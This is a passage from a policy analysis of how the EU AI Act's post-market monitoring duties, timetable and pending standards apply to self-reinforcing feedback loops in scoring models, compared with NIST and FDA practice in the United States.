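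The exemption depends on the harm that disclosure could do, which limits its scope. Disclosing monthly totals of checks and finds for each score band would rarely endanger a trial. The exemption also removes an obligation without forbidding the police to share anything. A force could run the comparison on its own computers and send the provider only the results. If the draft guidelines stand, the exemption makes no difference for forecasts about places, since Article 72 wouldn't apply to them.

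### When the duties begin

The amended timetable, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out on one page, contains these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's requirements |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
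| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements start for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements start for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The August 2027 deadline could affect medical devices. The Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including the sentence on feedback loops, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

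It is less clear whether post-market monitoring is already compulsory. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a database entry on new laws, reports that Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The text of Article 113 supports this date, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has no start date of its own, so the general date applies. Before the amendment, *Article 113* set a start date of 2 August 2027 for Article 6(1), which covers these products, "and the corresponding obligations". The new version drops that phrase, so monitoring of these products formally starts a year earlier than before, although their main requirements now start a year later. By the same reasoning, Articles 72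 and 73 also apply to Annex III systems.

In practice, though, these duties apply to almost nothing yet. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, has been postponed. Article 72 requires providers to check continued compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. Most importantly, Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's start date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. If the start date means the postponed dates, as the context suggests, the exemption covers every Annex III system now in use. A stricter reading is possible because other parts of Chapter III already apply. But an authority would struggle to enforce Article 72 against a lender before December 2027, and companies are focused on other duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses, names transparency, not monitoring, as the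 main new task for August 2026.

Under the exemption for older systems, a private lender can keep using an existing scorecard indefinitely after 2027 without coming under the Act, as long as the scorecard's design doesn't change significantly. The 2026 regulation also lets the provider sell further copies of the same type and model. It doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. If retraining doesn't count, a scorecard could learn from its own decisions for years without coming under Article 15, and the systems with the longest-running loops would be the least regulated.

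### Standards that are still missing

The Act states goals and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has accepted can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but then has to show that the method is good enough.

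The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The first draft reached public consultation only in October 2025, and it covers quality management rather than accuracy or robustness. In July 2026, the EU legislators gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. They also told the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product law.

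Article 72 originally required the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding template listing what monitoring plans must include. The amended version requires only guidance with a voluntary template. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the last permitted day, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use it before their main requirements start. That is enough time to write a plan but not to collect a year of data for comparison.

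### Practice in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in production and prepare a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers user input, appeals and overrides, incident response, changes to the system and its retirement. It also recommends letting affected communities report problems. These recommendations are broader than Article 72 and better suited to loops that drive people out of the data, but they set no test or threshold for detecting a loop.

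The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding powers over medical devices, and its approach to retraining is more concrete. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the agency can instead approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. According to the FDA's final guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The method covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, judge its performance and release the update.

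Such a plan sets out what the new version must achieve before retraining begins, so the manufacturer can't choose a convenient test afterwards. Whether it guards against a feedback loop depends on the test data. Suppose the new version of a sepsis model is tested on how well its predictions match patients' outcomes. If some patients did well because the old version's alerts led doctors to treat them, a model that has wrongly learned that these patients are safe could pass. The plan should therefore require test records that show who received treatment and why, and a correction for the treatment's effect on outcomes.

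The agency has not settled on a method for monitoring devices in use. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including which signals should trigger a closer look and how organisations respond when performance declines. Researchers on hospital monitoring list the same questions as unanswered.

### Should the law define detection?

In both the EU and the US, an organisation can have a monitoring plan without knowing what would count as finding a feedback loop. Nolte and colleagues criticise the AI Act for leaving "consistent" performance undefined and ask for standards and guidelines that explain how to measure it. Vague duties are also hard to enforce. If a provider tracks only overall accuracy and reports no problems, an authority has no agreed test it can use to dispute the report.

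There is still a strong case for keeping methods out of the law. The EU legislators argue that a flexible plan lets providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation, and there are statistical reasons to agree. If the Act had set a legal limit of 0.25 on the stability index, the police force in the earlier example would have complied despite an unmistakable shift, while a small charity with 20 cases a month might have exceeded the limit by chance. A legal duty to keep a randomised holdout group would suit a music service but could be indefensible for a sepsis alert. Standards bodies can also revise a method sooner than legislators can amend a regulation.

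This argument applies to tests and thresholds, but much less to records, because they can't be recreated later. The law could therefore leave the choice of statistics to standards and still require providers and deployers to keep origin labels, model versions, selection probabilities and a frozen copy of the initial data (or detailed counts, where privacy law requires deletion). It could also require each monitoring plan to state the smallest change that would lead to an investigation. An inspector could check all of this without deciding which test is best.

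Providers don't have to wait for such a rule. A lender that installs a scorecard in 2026 and starts keeping records in December 2027 will comply with the timetable, but its first batch of records will already contain more than a year of the scorecard's decisions.
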